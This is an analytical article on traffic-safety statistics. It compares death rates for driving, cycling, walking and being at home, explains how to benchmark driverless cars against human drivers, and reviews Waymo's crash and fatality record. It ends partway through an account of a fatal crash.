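Vehicles also kill people outside them. Goodall found that buses killed 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice the 0.8 for cars. Buses killed fewer than cars per 100 million vehicle-hours, at 17.8 compared with 20.9. Replacing car trips with bus trips would make a city's travellers much safer, but whether pedestrians would be safer too would depend on how many vehicles the change took off the road.

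For automated cars, Goodall recommends using vehicle-miles and vehicle-hours together, because a company could improve its record on either one alone without driving more safely. It could add easy miles on empty motorways, or hours by leaving cars idling in car parks. Goodall advises against person-miles and person-hours because a company could inflate them by putting extra riders in the back seat.

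### Driving, cycling and walking in England

Mindell and colleagues compared the risks of driving, cycling and walking in England using deaths and hospital admissions from 2007 to 2009, which they sorted with ICD-10 codes by age, sex and mode of travel. Official road casualty figures leave out pedestrians who fall on the pavement, while hospital figures for cyclists include falls away from the road. To make the comparison fair, they included falls on the highway for both pedestrians and cyclists and tried to exclude falls elsewhere. They counted drivers but not passengers.

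The distances came from the National Travel Survey, in which people keep a travel diary for a week. Mindell and colleagues converted these to time using average speeds of 39 km/h for driving, 12.2 km/h for cycling and 4.2 km/h for walking.

| | Deaths per billion km, men | Deaths per million hours, men | Deaths per billion km, women | Deaths per million hours, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3.8 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
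| Cycling | 37 | 0.45 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Walking | 61 | 0.26 | 30 | 0.13 |

For men, walking was 16 times as deadly as driving per kilometre but less than twice as deadly per hour. Walking was also deadlier than cycling per kilometre but less deadly per hour. Walking looks so dangerous per kilometre mostly because pedestrians are slow.

Cycling usually has a higher death rate than driving, but the reverse was true among men aged 17 to 20. Young male drivers died at a rate of 1.3 per million hours, about five times the rate of 0.24 for young male cyclists. The cycling figure is based on only ten deaths, but even the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.45, is far below the rate for drivers. The evidence is weaker per kilometre, where the rates were 33 for drivers and 20 for cyclists. The interval for cyclists runs from 10 to 37, so chance could explain that gap. Data from the Netherlands,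 which covered all car occupants, also showed higher hourly death rates in cars than on bicycles among people under 50.

Among older people, cycling was far more dangerous than driving. Male cyclists aged 70 and over had a rate of 2.2 deaths per million hours, the highest of any group in the study and about nine times the rate for male drivers of that age. More than half of those deaths were from falls rather than collisions, and some of the falls may not have happened on a road, because the code for them is a catch-all.

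The method favours drivers in two ways. First, the average for driving includes long motorway journeys, but a cyclist considering driving instead would mostly use local roads, which Mindell and colleagues estimate are about ten times as dangerous per kilometre as motorways. Second, the rates omit the harm that drivers do to others. Nearly 1,000 passengers and other road users died in crashes involving a male driver aged 17 to 20, compared with at most 373 of the young drivers themselves. The study also applied the same average speeds to every age and both sexes, which could skew the results in either direction. If young men cycle faster than average, they cover the same distance in fewer hours, and their true hourly risk is higher than 0.24. They would need to ride at more than 60 km/h to match the drivers' hourly risk.

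### An hour at home and an hour on the road

Home accidents killed 2.6 times as many Americans as traffic did in 2024. To compare the two per hour, the counts need dividing by the time people spend in each place:

deaths per person-hour = deaths in the year ÷ (population × hours per person per day × 365)

The hours come from the American Time Use Survey, in which people aged 15 and over account for one full day. Sherwood News reports that in 2024 they spent an average of 9.1 hours a day at home, excluding sleep and grooming. The survey does not record where people sleep. In *Homebound*, a study of how time at home has changed, Sharkey (2024) counts time in the yard as time at home and assumes that people sleep at home. On the same assumption, adding the 9.04 hours of sleep that Fortune (2025) reports for 2024 and about 0.67 hours of grooming gives 18.8 hours a day at home. Travel by all modes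 takes 0.99 hours a day, the sum of the travel entries for 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*.

With a population of 340.1 million, the rates are as follows.

| Deaths in 2024 | Number | Hours a day | Deaths per million person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All home accidents | 107,800 | 18.8 | 0.046 |
| Home accidents except poisoning | 49,500 | 18.8 | 0.021 |
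| Home accidents except poisoning and falls | 17,000 | 18.8 | 0.007 |
| All traffic | 41,241 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Traffic, occupants of passenger vehicles | 22,800 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

An hour of travel was about seven times as deadly as an hour at home, or about 16 times as deadly if we exclude poisoning deaths. An average hour of travel carried a risk of about a third of a micromort, the unit Howard proposed.

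Excluding pedestrians, cyclists and others killed outside passenger vehicles lowers the traffic rate to 0.19 deaths per million hours, still four times the rate at home. The 0.19 figure is probably a little low, because the 0.99 hours include time on foot, on trains and in planes. It is close to the 0.20 implied by Savage's figures, though the two calculations use different years and different sources for exposure.

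The survey hours leave out children under 15 and people in institutions, and they probably count the hours of lorry and bus drivers as work rather than travel. These gaps are too small to change the order. Even if deaths did not rise, Americans would have to travel for more than seven hours a day for the traffic death rate to fall to the rate at home.

Adjusting for sleep makes more difference. If every fatal home accident happened while the victim was awake, the home rate would be 0.089 deaths per million waking hours. Even in this comparison, the most favourable to driving, traffic would be about four times as deadly as being at home, and riding in a car about twice as deadly.

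### Why hours suit driving better than overdoses or falls

An hourly rate is useful for making decisions if an extra hour adds roughly the average risk. This is roughly true of driving, because each extra hour brings more junctions and more encounters with other vehicles. The match isn't exact, because people who drive a lot tend to do more of it on motorways, and Rolison and Moutari cite a study in which low-mileage drivers had six times the crash rate of high-mileage drivers. Still, someone who gives up half of an ordinary week's driving can expect to avoid about half the risk.

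A fentanyl user's risk of overdose depends on the dose and its strength, not on hours spent at home, and an extra hour at home does not noticeably raise the risk of poisoning for someone who takes no drugs. Poisoning deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but Americans did not cut their time at home by that much. Sherwood News reports that waking time at home rose from 7.7 hours a day in 2003 to 9.1 in 2024. With sleep and grooming included, total time at home rose only about 8 percent, which can explain very little of the much larger rise in overdose deaths.

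Frailty affects the risk of dying in a fall more than exposure time does. In the English data, women aged 70 and over walked about a sixth less far in total than women in their sixties, but 117 of the older women died in falls on the highway, compared with 7 of the younger ones. The older women's death rate per kilometre was therefore about 20 times as high. Mindell and colleagues also note that older people's main problem in traffic is that a given injury is more likely to kill them. In the United States, the death rate from falls at age 98 is about 0.9 per million hours of life, awake or asleep. That is more than twice the rate for an average hour of travel, but an average for all homes does not show it.

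The average home rate of 0.046 therefore describes hardly anyone. It is too high for a healthy 40-year-old who doesn't use drugs and too low for a frail 95-year-old. If the healthy adult stays in for an evening instead of driving, their risk at home is probably closer to the 0.007 that remains after removing poisoning and falls, or about a twenty-fifth of the risk of spending the same time in a car. (Removing every fall slightly understates the risk, since some healthy adults do die on stairs and ladders.) For the 95-year-old, being at home could easily be riskier than being in a car.

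### Minutes of life lost per hour of driving

Another way to express an hourly risk is as an average loss of life:

life lost per hour = deaths per person-hour × average life lost per death

People killed in traffic in 2024 lost an average of about 36 years of life, or 19 million minutes. Multiplying that by the occupants' rate of 0.19 deaths per million hours gives about 3.5 minutes of life lost for each hour in a car. The rate for all traffic deaths gives 6.4 minutes. Both figures are averages over many people, almost all of whom lose nothing while a very few lose decades.

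Redelmeier and Bayoumi (2010) made a much higher estimate in *Time Lost by Driving Fast in the United States*. Using a computer model based on national data, they concluded that an hour of driving shortens life expectancy by about 20 minutes because of the chance of a crash. If each death means the loss of 36 years of life, this would require more than one death per million hours, about three times the rate for all traffic in 2024.

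The difference seems to come from what they counted. Redelmeier told the Red Deer Advocate that the 20 minutes add up to about 45,000 deaths a year, roughly the total for the United States and Canada, including people outside the driver's car. At 36 years lost per death, that is about 14 billion hours of life. Americans alone drive for some 70 billion hours a year, by an AAA estimate that appears to cover drivers and not passengers. Deaths would then account for at most about 12 of the 20 minutes. Sunnybrook's *Slower Driving Leads to Longer Life Expectancy* (2010), an announcement from the hospital where Redelmeier works, attributes the loss to fatal crashes but also states that the model included time lost through injuries and damaged property, which could account for the rest.

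The 20-minute figure is therefore best read as a broad estimate of the harm from crashes per hour driven, including harm to other people. For a traveller's own risk of death, 3 or 4 minutes is a better estimate.

Redelmeier and Bayoumi also used the model to find the speed at which drivers would lose the least total time to travel and crashes. Slowing down by an average of 3 km/h gave the best result and saved the average driver about 3.6 hours a year. This is relevant to Morris's argument about speed because the model compares the same journeys at different speeds, and the slower drivers lost less time in total. So at ordinary speeds, a rate per mile would also show the danger of driving faster, although this result comes from a model, not an experiment with real drivers.

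A more recent study estimates that keeping to the speed limit would add about 54 seconds to the average driver's day, over 28.6 miles (Fortune, 2026). Driving that far takes about an hour at Goodall's average speed, so the driver loses about 3.5 minutes of life expectancy that day. If keeping to the limit reduced the risk of death by more than about a quarter, drivers would lose more time by speeding than they saved. If deaths of people outside the car are also counted, a reduction of about a seventh would be enough.

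## What the average human driving death rate contains

Traffic crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). The rate in 2024 was 1.19. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, with 16,750 deaths. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05. Comparing the 2026 figure with the full-year rate for 2025 would exaggerate the improvement, because the first half had a lower rate than the second in every year from 2014 to 2025.

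The choice of comparison year can matter more than the latest change in the death rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) shows that the rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell. A driverless fleet with a rate of 1.10 would look 20 percent safer than human drivers in 2021 but no safer than those in 2025.

### How a few miles can supply many deaths

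The national rate is a weighted average of the rates for different kinds of driving:

average rate = sum over all kinds of driving of (share of miles × death rate)

share of deaths from one kind = share of miles × death rate ÷ average rate

A kind of driving that makes up 2 percent of miles and has ten times the average death rate therefore accounts for 20 percent of deaths. NHTSA's 2025 figures are detailed enough to fill in the whole formula for road types. The rates below are averages of NHTSA's monthly rates. Dividing the deaths on each type of road by its rate gives the miles driven there, which are used to calculate the shares. These mileages add up to within 0.1 percent of the official total.

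| Type of road, 2025 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Share of miles | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban interstates | 0.48 | 18% | 8% |
| Rural interstates | 0.66 | 8% | 5% |
| Urban local and collector roads | 0.81 | 16% | 12% |
| Urban arterials (main roads) | 1.17 | 35% | 37% |
| Rural arterials | 1.77 | 12% | 20% |
| Rural local and collector roads | 1.91 | 11% | 18% |

Rural roads other than interstates account for 23 percent of miles driven and 38 percent of deaths. A mile on a rural local road is about four times as deadly as a mile on an urban interstate.

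Death rates differ even more by seat belt use. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) puts belt use among adults in front seats at 91.2 percent, yet among those killed in passenger vehicles, 48 percent of people whose belt use was known were unbelted. If 8.8 percent of travellers account for 48 percent of deaths, their death rate is 5.5 times the average and the rate for belted travellers is 0.57 times the average, which makes the unbelted nearly ten times as likely to die over the same distance. The belt itself explains only part of this difference, because people who leave it off tend to take other risks. Among drivers who died, 64 percent of those over the alcohol limit were unbelted, compared with 41 percent of those with no alcohol in their blood, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). Automation alone would not remove this part of the average,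 because passengers in driverless cars can also leave their belts off.

### Alcohol, speed, time and age

In 2024, 11,904 people died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. That was 30 percent of all traffic deaths, though NHTSA warns that the figure does not mean alcohol caused every crash. Of those killed in these crashes, 61 percent were the drunk drivers, 12 percent were their passengers, and 27 percent were people outside the drunk driver's vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

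To use the formula to calculate how dangerous a drunk mile is, we need to know the share of miles that people drive drunk. We can't get this from crash records, because they don't include trips that end safely. A drunk mile would be about 42 times as deadly as any other if drunk drivers covered 1 percent of all miles, and about 14 times as deadly if they covered 3 percent.

Crashes in which at least one driver was speeding accounted for 29 percent of deaths. That share can't be added to the 30 percent for alcohol because the two groups overlap. NHTSA's *Speeding, 2024 Data* (2026) reports that 37 percent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were over the alcohol limit.

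The time of a crash also partly reflects drinking. About 54 percent of deaths in 2024 happened between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and 41 percent happened between Friday evening and Monday morning, which is 36 percent of the week. On weekend nights, 35 percent of the drivers in fatal crashes were drunk, compared with 8 percent during the day on weekdays. Fewer cars are on the road at night, so the death rate per mile is probably much higher than during the day, but NHTSA doesn't publish the mileage figures needed to calculate the difference.

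Drivers under 25 made up 18 percent of drivers of known age in fatal crashes in 2024. They held about 12 percent of driving licences, according to older figures in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023). Drivers aged 75 and over made up 7 percent of both the drivers in fatal crashes and the licence holders, but this comparison understates their risk per mile if they drive less than other people.

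In 2025, 63 percent of the passenger vehicle occupants who died were in vehicles at least ten years old. Some of that share reflects how many old cars are on the road, and some may reflect weaker crash protection. Driverless fleets mostly use fairly new cars, so if newer cars protect people better, part of a fleet's advantage over the average would come from the car and not the software.

### A careful driver's crash rate

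A self-driving car that only matches the average human driver is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober". In the work where he compared cars with buses and lifts, he also calculated how often people crash when they drive well.

The data came from a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars and recorded their everyday trips. More than 3,500 people took part and drove over 30 million miles. Analysts checked 905 crashes for signs of impairment, tiredness, distraction or driver error. They also checked 19,732 short clips of driving without a crash to see how common each of these was in ordinary driving.

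Goodall used the term "model driving" for driving that was sober, rested, attentive and cautious. It accounted for 12.3 percent of the crashes, but he also needed its share of all driving. He worked this out from the figures for distraction, which was present in 68.3 percent of crashes and 51.93 percent of clips, and which doubled the crash rate compared with model driving:

2 = (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ share of model driving)

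Model driving made up 18.7 percent of driving but only 12.3 percent of crashes, so the crash rate for all driving was about 1.5 times the rate for model driving. All driving produced 20.2 crashes per million miles, adjusted for the ages of US drivers. Dividing that by 1.5 gives about 13.5 for model driving, which is a third lower.

Attention accounts for most of the difference. Attentive drivers, including those who didn't meet the other conditions, crashed 13.5 times per million miles, and cautious drivers crashed 14.8 times. The rate for sober driving was 20.1, only half a percent below the rate for all driving.

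That last result shows why the one-third reduction can't simply be applied to deaths. Drunk driving hardly affects the count of all crashes, yet 30 percent of traffic deaths involve a drunk driver. The study counted every contact its analysts could find, including low-speed bumps that did no damage. In Goodall's later tabulation of the same study, about three-quarters of the crashes were minor, and only about 1 percent set off an airbag. At the national rate for 2024, police recorded roughly one fatal crash for every 1,800 crashes of the kind the study counted. The study's 30 million miles of driving would, on average, produce less than one death, which is far too few to measure a careful driver's death rate. People who agree to have a camera in their car may also drive drunk less often than others.

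In NHTSA's records, 68 percent of the 41,912 drivers of passenger vehicles involved in fatal crashes in 2024 were neither over the alcohol limit nor speeding. Even if such drivers covered almost every mile, their rate of involvement in fatal crashes would be about 68 percent of the average. If they covered 90 percent of the miles, it would be 75 percent. By this rough estimate, the rate for drivers who stay under the alcohol limit and don't speed seems to be at most a third below the average.

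The check could understate the benefit of careful driving for two reasons. First, police record distraction poorly. They noted it in crashes that caused 8 percent of deaths, while the cameras found it in about half of ordinary driving. Second, some of the sober drivers were in a fatal crash only because a drunk or speeding driver hit them, and those crashes would also disappear if everyone drove carefully.

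### Why automation would not remove 94 percent of crashes

According to an often repeated NHTSA estimate, driver error contributes to 94 percent of crashes. Goodall disagrees with people who infer from this that cars without human drivers would have 94 percent fewer crashes, partly because human drivers will still run into driverless cars.

Suppose every crash involves two cars and one driver's mistake, and that a driverless car's software never makes one. The driverless car would cause no crashes, but other drivers would still hit it as often as they hit anyone else, so it would be in half as many crashes as the average human-driven car. If such cars replaced one driver in ten at random, a tenth of the mistakes would disappear, and total crashes would fall by about a tenth.

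Software also makes mistakes, including some that a person would not make, and the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how many. A "contributing factor" need not be the only cause of a crash. A driver who reacts late on an icy bend has made an error, but a self-driving car might slide off the same bend. Goodall's careful drivers avoided the behaviours usually blamed for crashes and still crashed two-thirds as often as everyone else.

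Where an automated car drives also affects how often other vehicles hit it. In an earlier study, Goodall found that other vehicles struck automated test cars from behind at five times the rate for human-driven cars, but much of the difference arose because the test cars did more of their driving in towns.

### Deaths and vehicles involved

Suppose two cars each drive a million miles and then collide, killing one person. The death rate is one per two million vehicle-miles, or 0.5 per million. But each car has been in one fatal crash in a million miles, so the rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 1 per million. If one of the cars is driverless and an analyst compares its involvement rate with the average death rate, it will look twice as dangerous as average, even though the average comes entirely from these two cars and their records are identical.

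An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by counting only deaths inside the driverless car. If the only person killed was in the other car, the driverless car's death rate would then be zero.

Nationally, there were 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2024, while 55,620 drivers were involved in fatal crashes, or 1.69 per 100 million vehicle-miles. A driverless fleet whose vehicles were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of 1.69 per 100 million miles would match the average for all vehicles, but it would look 42 percent worse if that rate were compared with the death rate.

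*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) identified this kind of mismatch in several earlier studies, which compared crashes per mile for all traffic with crashed vehicles per mile for automated fleets. The researchers consider the error serious enough to invalidate a comparison. They all worked for Waymo, a driverless taxi company, and correcting the error makes automated fleets look better, but the correction is arithmetically valid regardless of who makes it.

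### Building a matched benchmark

A fair benchmark describes human driving in the same conditions as the driverless cars, starting with location. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated death rate per 100 million miles was 0.49 in Massachusetts, 1.13 in California, 1.55 in Arizona and 1.60 in Mississippi. A company could lower its death rate by moving its fleet from Phoenix to Los Angeles, without changing its software. State figures are still crude because they mix city streets with country roads.

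Road type can matter as much as place. Goodall's study of partial automation examined crash reports from the carmaker Tesla, whose Autopilot system steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. Cars using Autopilot appeared to crash 43 percent less often per mile than Teslas using only safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But about 93 percent of the Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30 percent of the others, and in the naturalistic data cars crashed 2.01 times as often off freeways as on them. Counting freeway crashes as 1 per mile, the two mixes of roads give these expected rates:

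Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Safety features only: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The roads alone would make the Autopilot rate 37 percent lower. After adjusting for them, Goodall found a difference of only 10 percent.

The size of that correction depends on which crashes the 2.01 describes. Goodall took it from crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to police, but Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. In the naturalistic data, airbag crashes were about as common on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26). Using those rates would remove the correction and leave the 43 percent unchanged. But they come from only about nine crashes, so they are too uncertain to support Tesla's claim. They do show that a correction worked out for one severity of crash may be wrong for another.

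The benchmark should also match the fleet's driving by time of day and type of vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies they reviewed had controlled for time of day, weather or traffic density, mostly because the necessary mileage figures didn't exist. To match vehicle type, researchers usually leave motorcycles and heavy lorries out of both the crashes and the miles. Leaving them out of only one distorts the rate. The benchmark should also cover the same years as the fleet's record. Scanlon and colleagues used crash data from 2021, the newest available from all their sources, but the national death rate that year was 25 percent higher than in 2025.

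The definition of a crash can change the answer completely. Police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024, or 1.9 per million vehicle-miles, while the naturalistic study found 20.2. Suppose a driverless fleet reports every scrape and has 5 crashes per million miles. It would look more than twice as bad as the police figure and four times as good as the naturalistic one. (Part of the gap between the two human rates arises because police count a collision between two cars once.)

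Police figures also need correcting for crashes that never reach the records:

estimated crashes = recorded crashes ÷ share of crashes recorded

Goodall cites estimates that people don't report 15 percent of injury crashes and 24 percent of crashes that only damage property. Another 9 percent of injury crashes and 24 percent of damage-only crashes are reported but never entered in a database. On these estimates, the records include 76 percent of injury crashes and 52 percent of damage-only crashes, and correcting for the missing ones would raise the 2024 total from 6.2 million to about 10.8 million crashes. The true total may be higher, because the estimates rely partly on telephone surveys and people forget minor collisions. Fatal crashes need little correction because NHTSA tries to include all of them in its register.

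A local benchmark can still be doubtful. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers on trips within the city, excluding freeways. It also examines a benchmark used by the driverless taxi company Cruise, which put human ride-hail drivers in the city at one crash for every 15,414 miles. That is about 65 crashes per million miles, three times the national naturalistic rate. Dense traffic could explain some of the difference, but Chen and Shladover suspected that the researchers who produced the benchmark had counted some crashes twice after combining two sets of data, which would inflate the human rate and make any driverless fleet look safer by comparison.

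### When the average is the right baseline

One argument for using the average is that if all kinds of people switch to driverless cars, the cars will replace some drunk, distracted and reckless driving and prevent the deaths it causes. Leaving those deaths out of the baseline would underestimate the lives saved. Scanlon and colleagues point out that researchers assessed seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control against the crash record of the existing fleet, which included crashes caused by careless drivers.

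The argument holds if the miles that driverless cars take over are a fair sample of all miles:

lives saved = human deaths on the replaced miles − deaths with driverless cars on those miles

The effect of driverless cars on road deaths depends heavily on who stops driving. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2 percent of miles, an invented figure, and account for the 30 percent of deaths that occur in crashes involving them. At the 2024 average death rate, there would be 17.9 deaths per 100 million drunk miles and 0.85 per 100 million other miles. Now suppose driverless cars replace 100 billion miles of human driving, about 3 percent of the US total.

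| Miles replaced | Deaths with human drivers | Change if driverless cars have a rate of 0.6 | Change if they have a rate of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair sample, 2% drunk | 1,190 | 590 fewer | 190 fewer |
| Sober miles only | 850 | 250 fewer | 150 more |
| 10% drunk | 2,550 | 1,950 fewer | 1,550 fewer |

A car with a rate of 1.0 is safer than the average driver. It would still cause extra deaths if only sober people switched to it, but it would save many lives if most of its riders would otherwise have driven drunk.

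Driverless cars could replace drivers who are more dangerous than average or drivers who are safer. A driverless taxi outside a bar on a Saturday night could well replace a drunk driver, since drunk driving is most common then. But many of its passengers would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi or a bus, and for them the right baseline is a sober professional driver. Privately owned driverless cars might attract safer drivers than average, at least at first. Goodall estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11 percent, which suggests that these owners belonged to safer age groups than the public.

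The national average also fits some types of road better than others. On urban streets other than interstates, the 2025 death rate was about 1.06, close to the national 1.10, so a city taxi service that stays off freeways could use the national figure with little error from road type alone. On urban interstates, the national figure is more than twice the true rate, so using it would overstate the deaths that driverless cars prevent. On rural roads other than interstates, where the rate was about 1.8, it would greatly underestimate the deaths they could prevent. These roads have the most deaths per mile, but driverless taxi services have started in large cities.

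## What driverless cars' crash records show about deaths

A fleet of driverless cars could cover 50 million miles without a fatal crash and still be no safer than human drivers. At the 2024 national average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, human driving over that distance would lead to about 0.6 deaths, so even a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would most likely have none. Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but not enough to show that they have fewer deaths.

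### Miles needed to show a low death rate

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *d* per mile, a very small number. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *d*. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, which is very close to e^(−*dn*). A long run without a death is good evidence that the true rate is below *d* if such a run would be unlikely at a rate of *d*. Statisticians usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance of 5 percent:

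e^(−death rate × miles) = 0.05

miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ death rate = 3.0 ÷ death rate

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

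This is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles to show. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

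Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company's cars passed a million miles with no human behind the wheel in January 2023. The total reached about 50 million by the end of 2024, more than 220 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At the latest pace of about 17 million miles a month, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in July. But their rule no longer applies, because it requires that there be no deaths and there has been at least one.

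### Waymo's results

Waymo's September 2026 release covers those 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and excludes motorways. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer causing any injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated. The percentages imply 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark, and 183 causing any injury, compared with about 1,024.

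The comparison counts all crashes in which something touched the Waymo car while it was in traffic, regardless of fault. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people in other vehicles. The human benchmark comes from police records, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent of them go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, which if anything understates its advantage there.

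With 183 injury crashes, chance cannot explain a gap this large. There were far fewer serious crashes, but three against 58 still gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction.

The reductions are greatest in the kinds of crash that a driver tends to cause. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's 72, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 48 percent (88 compared with 169).

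Most of the driverless Waymo crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag seem to be other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might plausibly have been partly to blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which may be biased in favor of its cars, but a company would find it hard to disguise which vehicle hit which in so many cases.

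### The insurers' study

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared the crashes they judged reportable with police-recorded crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

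Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They rejected 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because Waymo had to report even scratched bumpers, which people seldom do. Of the 64 crashes they kept, the researchers were sure about 25 and classed the other 39 as "maybe" cases. Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's rate 88 percent below the human rate. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the reports from all companies. They found them in 16 percent of the crashes they had rejected and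 68 percent of those they were sure about.

The table sets the study's results beside the reductions in injury crashes that Waymo published for its longer record.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Difference in injury crashes, Waymo's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
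| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 84% lower |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin result is based on too few miles to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo's true crash rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

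Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the insurers' study found a small gap between Waymo and human drivers there. Waymo had 25 crashes, compared with 38 expected at the human rate, and the interval for the reduction runs from about 4 to 58 percent. Waymo's own rate was only moderately higher than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but the human rate was notably low. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the low human rate may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

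The data support that suggestion. Injury crashes made up 53 percent of the human crashes on record in the San Francisco area, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Either crashes around San Francisco are unusually harmful or many minor ones go unrecorded. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting, $300 compared with $1,000 in California, so the Phoenix records include more minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent below the human rate.

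The benchmark also depends on the choice of area. The San Francisco urban area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards those streets and comes to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the insurers' figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes raises a rate by only about half, so it explains less than a third of that ratio. Most of the rest probably comes from the location weighting, so any doubt about the weighting also applies to the 90 percent figure.

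### Why 68 percent and 82 percent can both be right

The 68 percent and 82 percent figures differ mostly because they cover different crashes. The first includes every crash worth reporting to the police, even those that only damaged property, while the second covers crashes with injuries. When Teoh and colleagues looked at injuries alone, they found an 81 percent reduction.

The underlying rates still differ a good deal. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the insurers' study, by Teoh and colleagues, reports 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo kept minor injuries in its own count and raised the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues left the human records unadjusted and removed the minor crashes from Waymo's count. Each method makes the two rates comparable, so the ratios are almost the same.

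The studies agree, which makes a large error in either method less likely, but they are not fully independent. Both use Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports it files with NHTSA, so misreporting would affect both. However, Waymo is legally required to report these crashes, and anyone hurt in one has a reason to come forward.

### Fatal crashes involving driverless cars

News and crash reports describe three fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the United States up to August 2026. All three involved a Waymo with nobody inside.

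On 19 January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, killing a 27-year-old man. One of the waiting cars was a Waymo. According to an incident tracker on the website Humanoid Liability, police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter.

The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. A Waymo was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson cited in Boing Boing (2025). The motorcyclist died in hospital.

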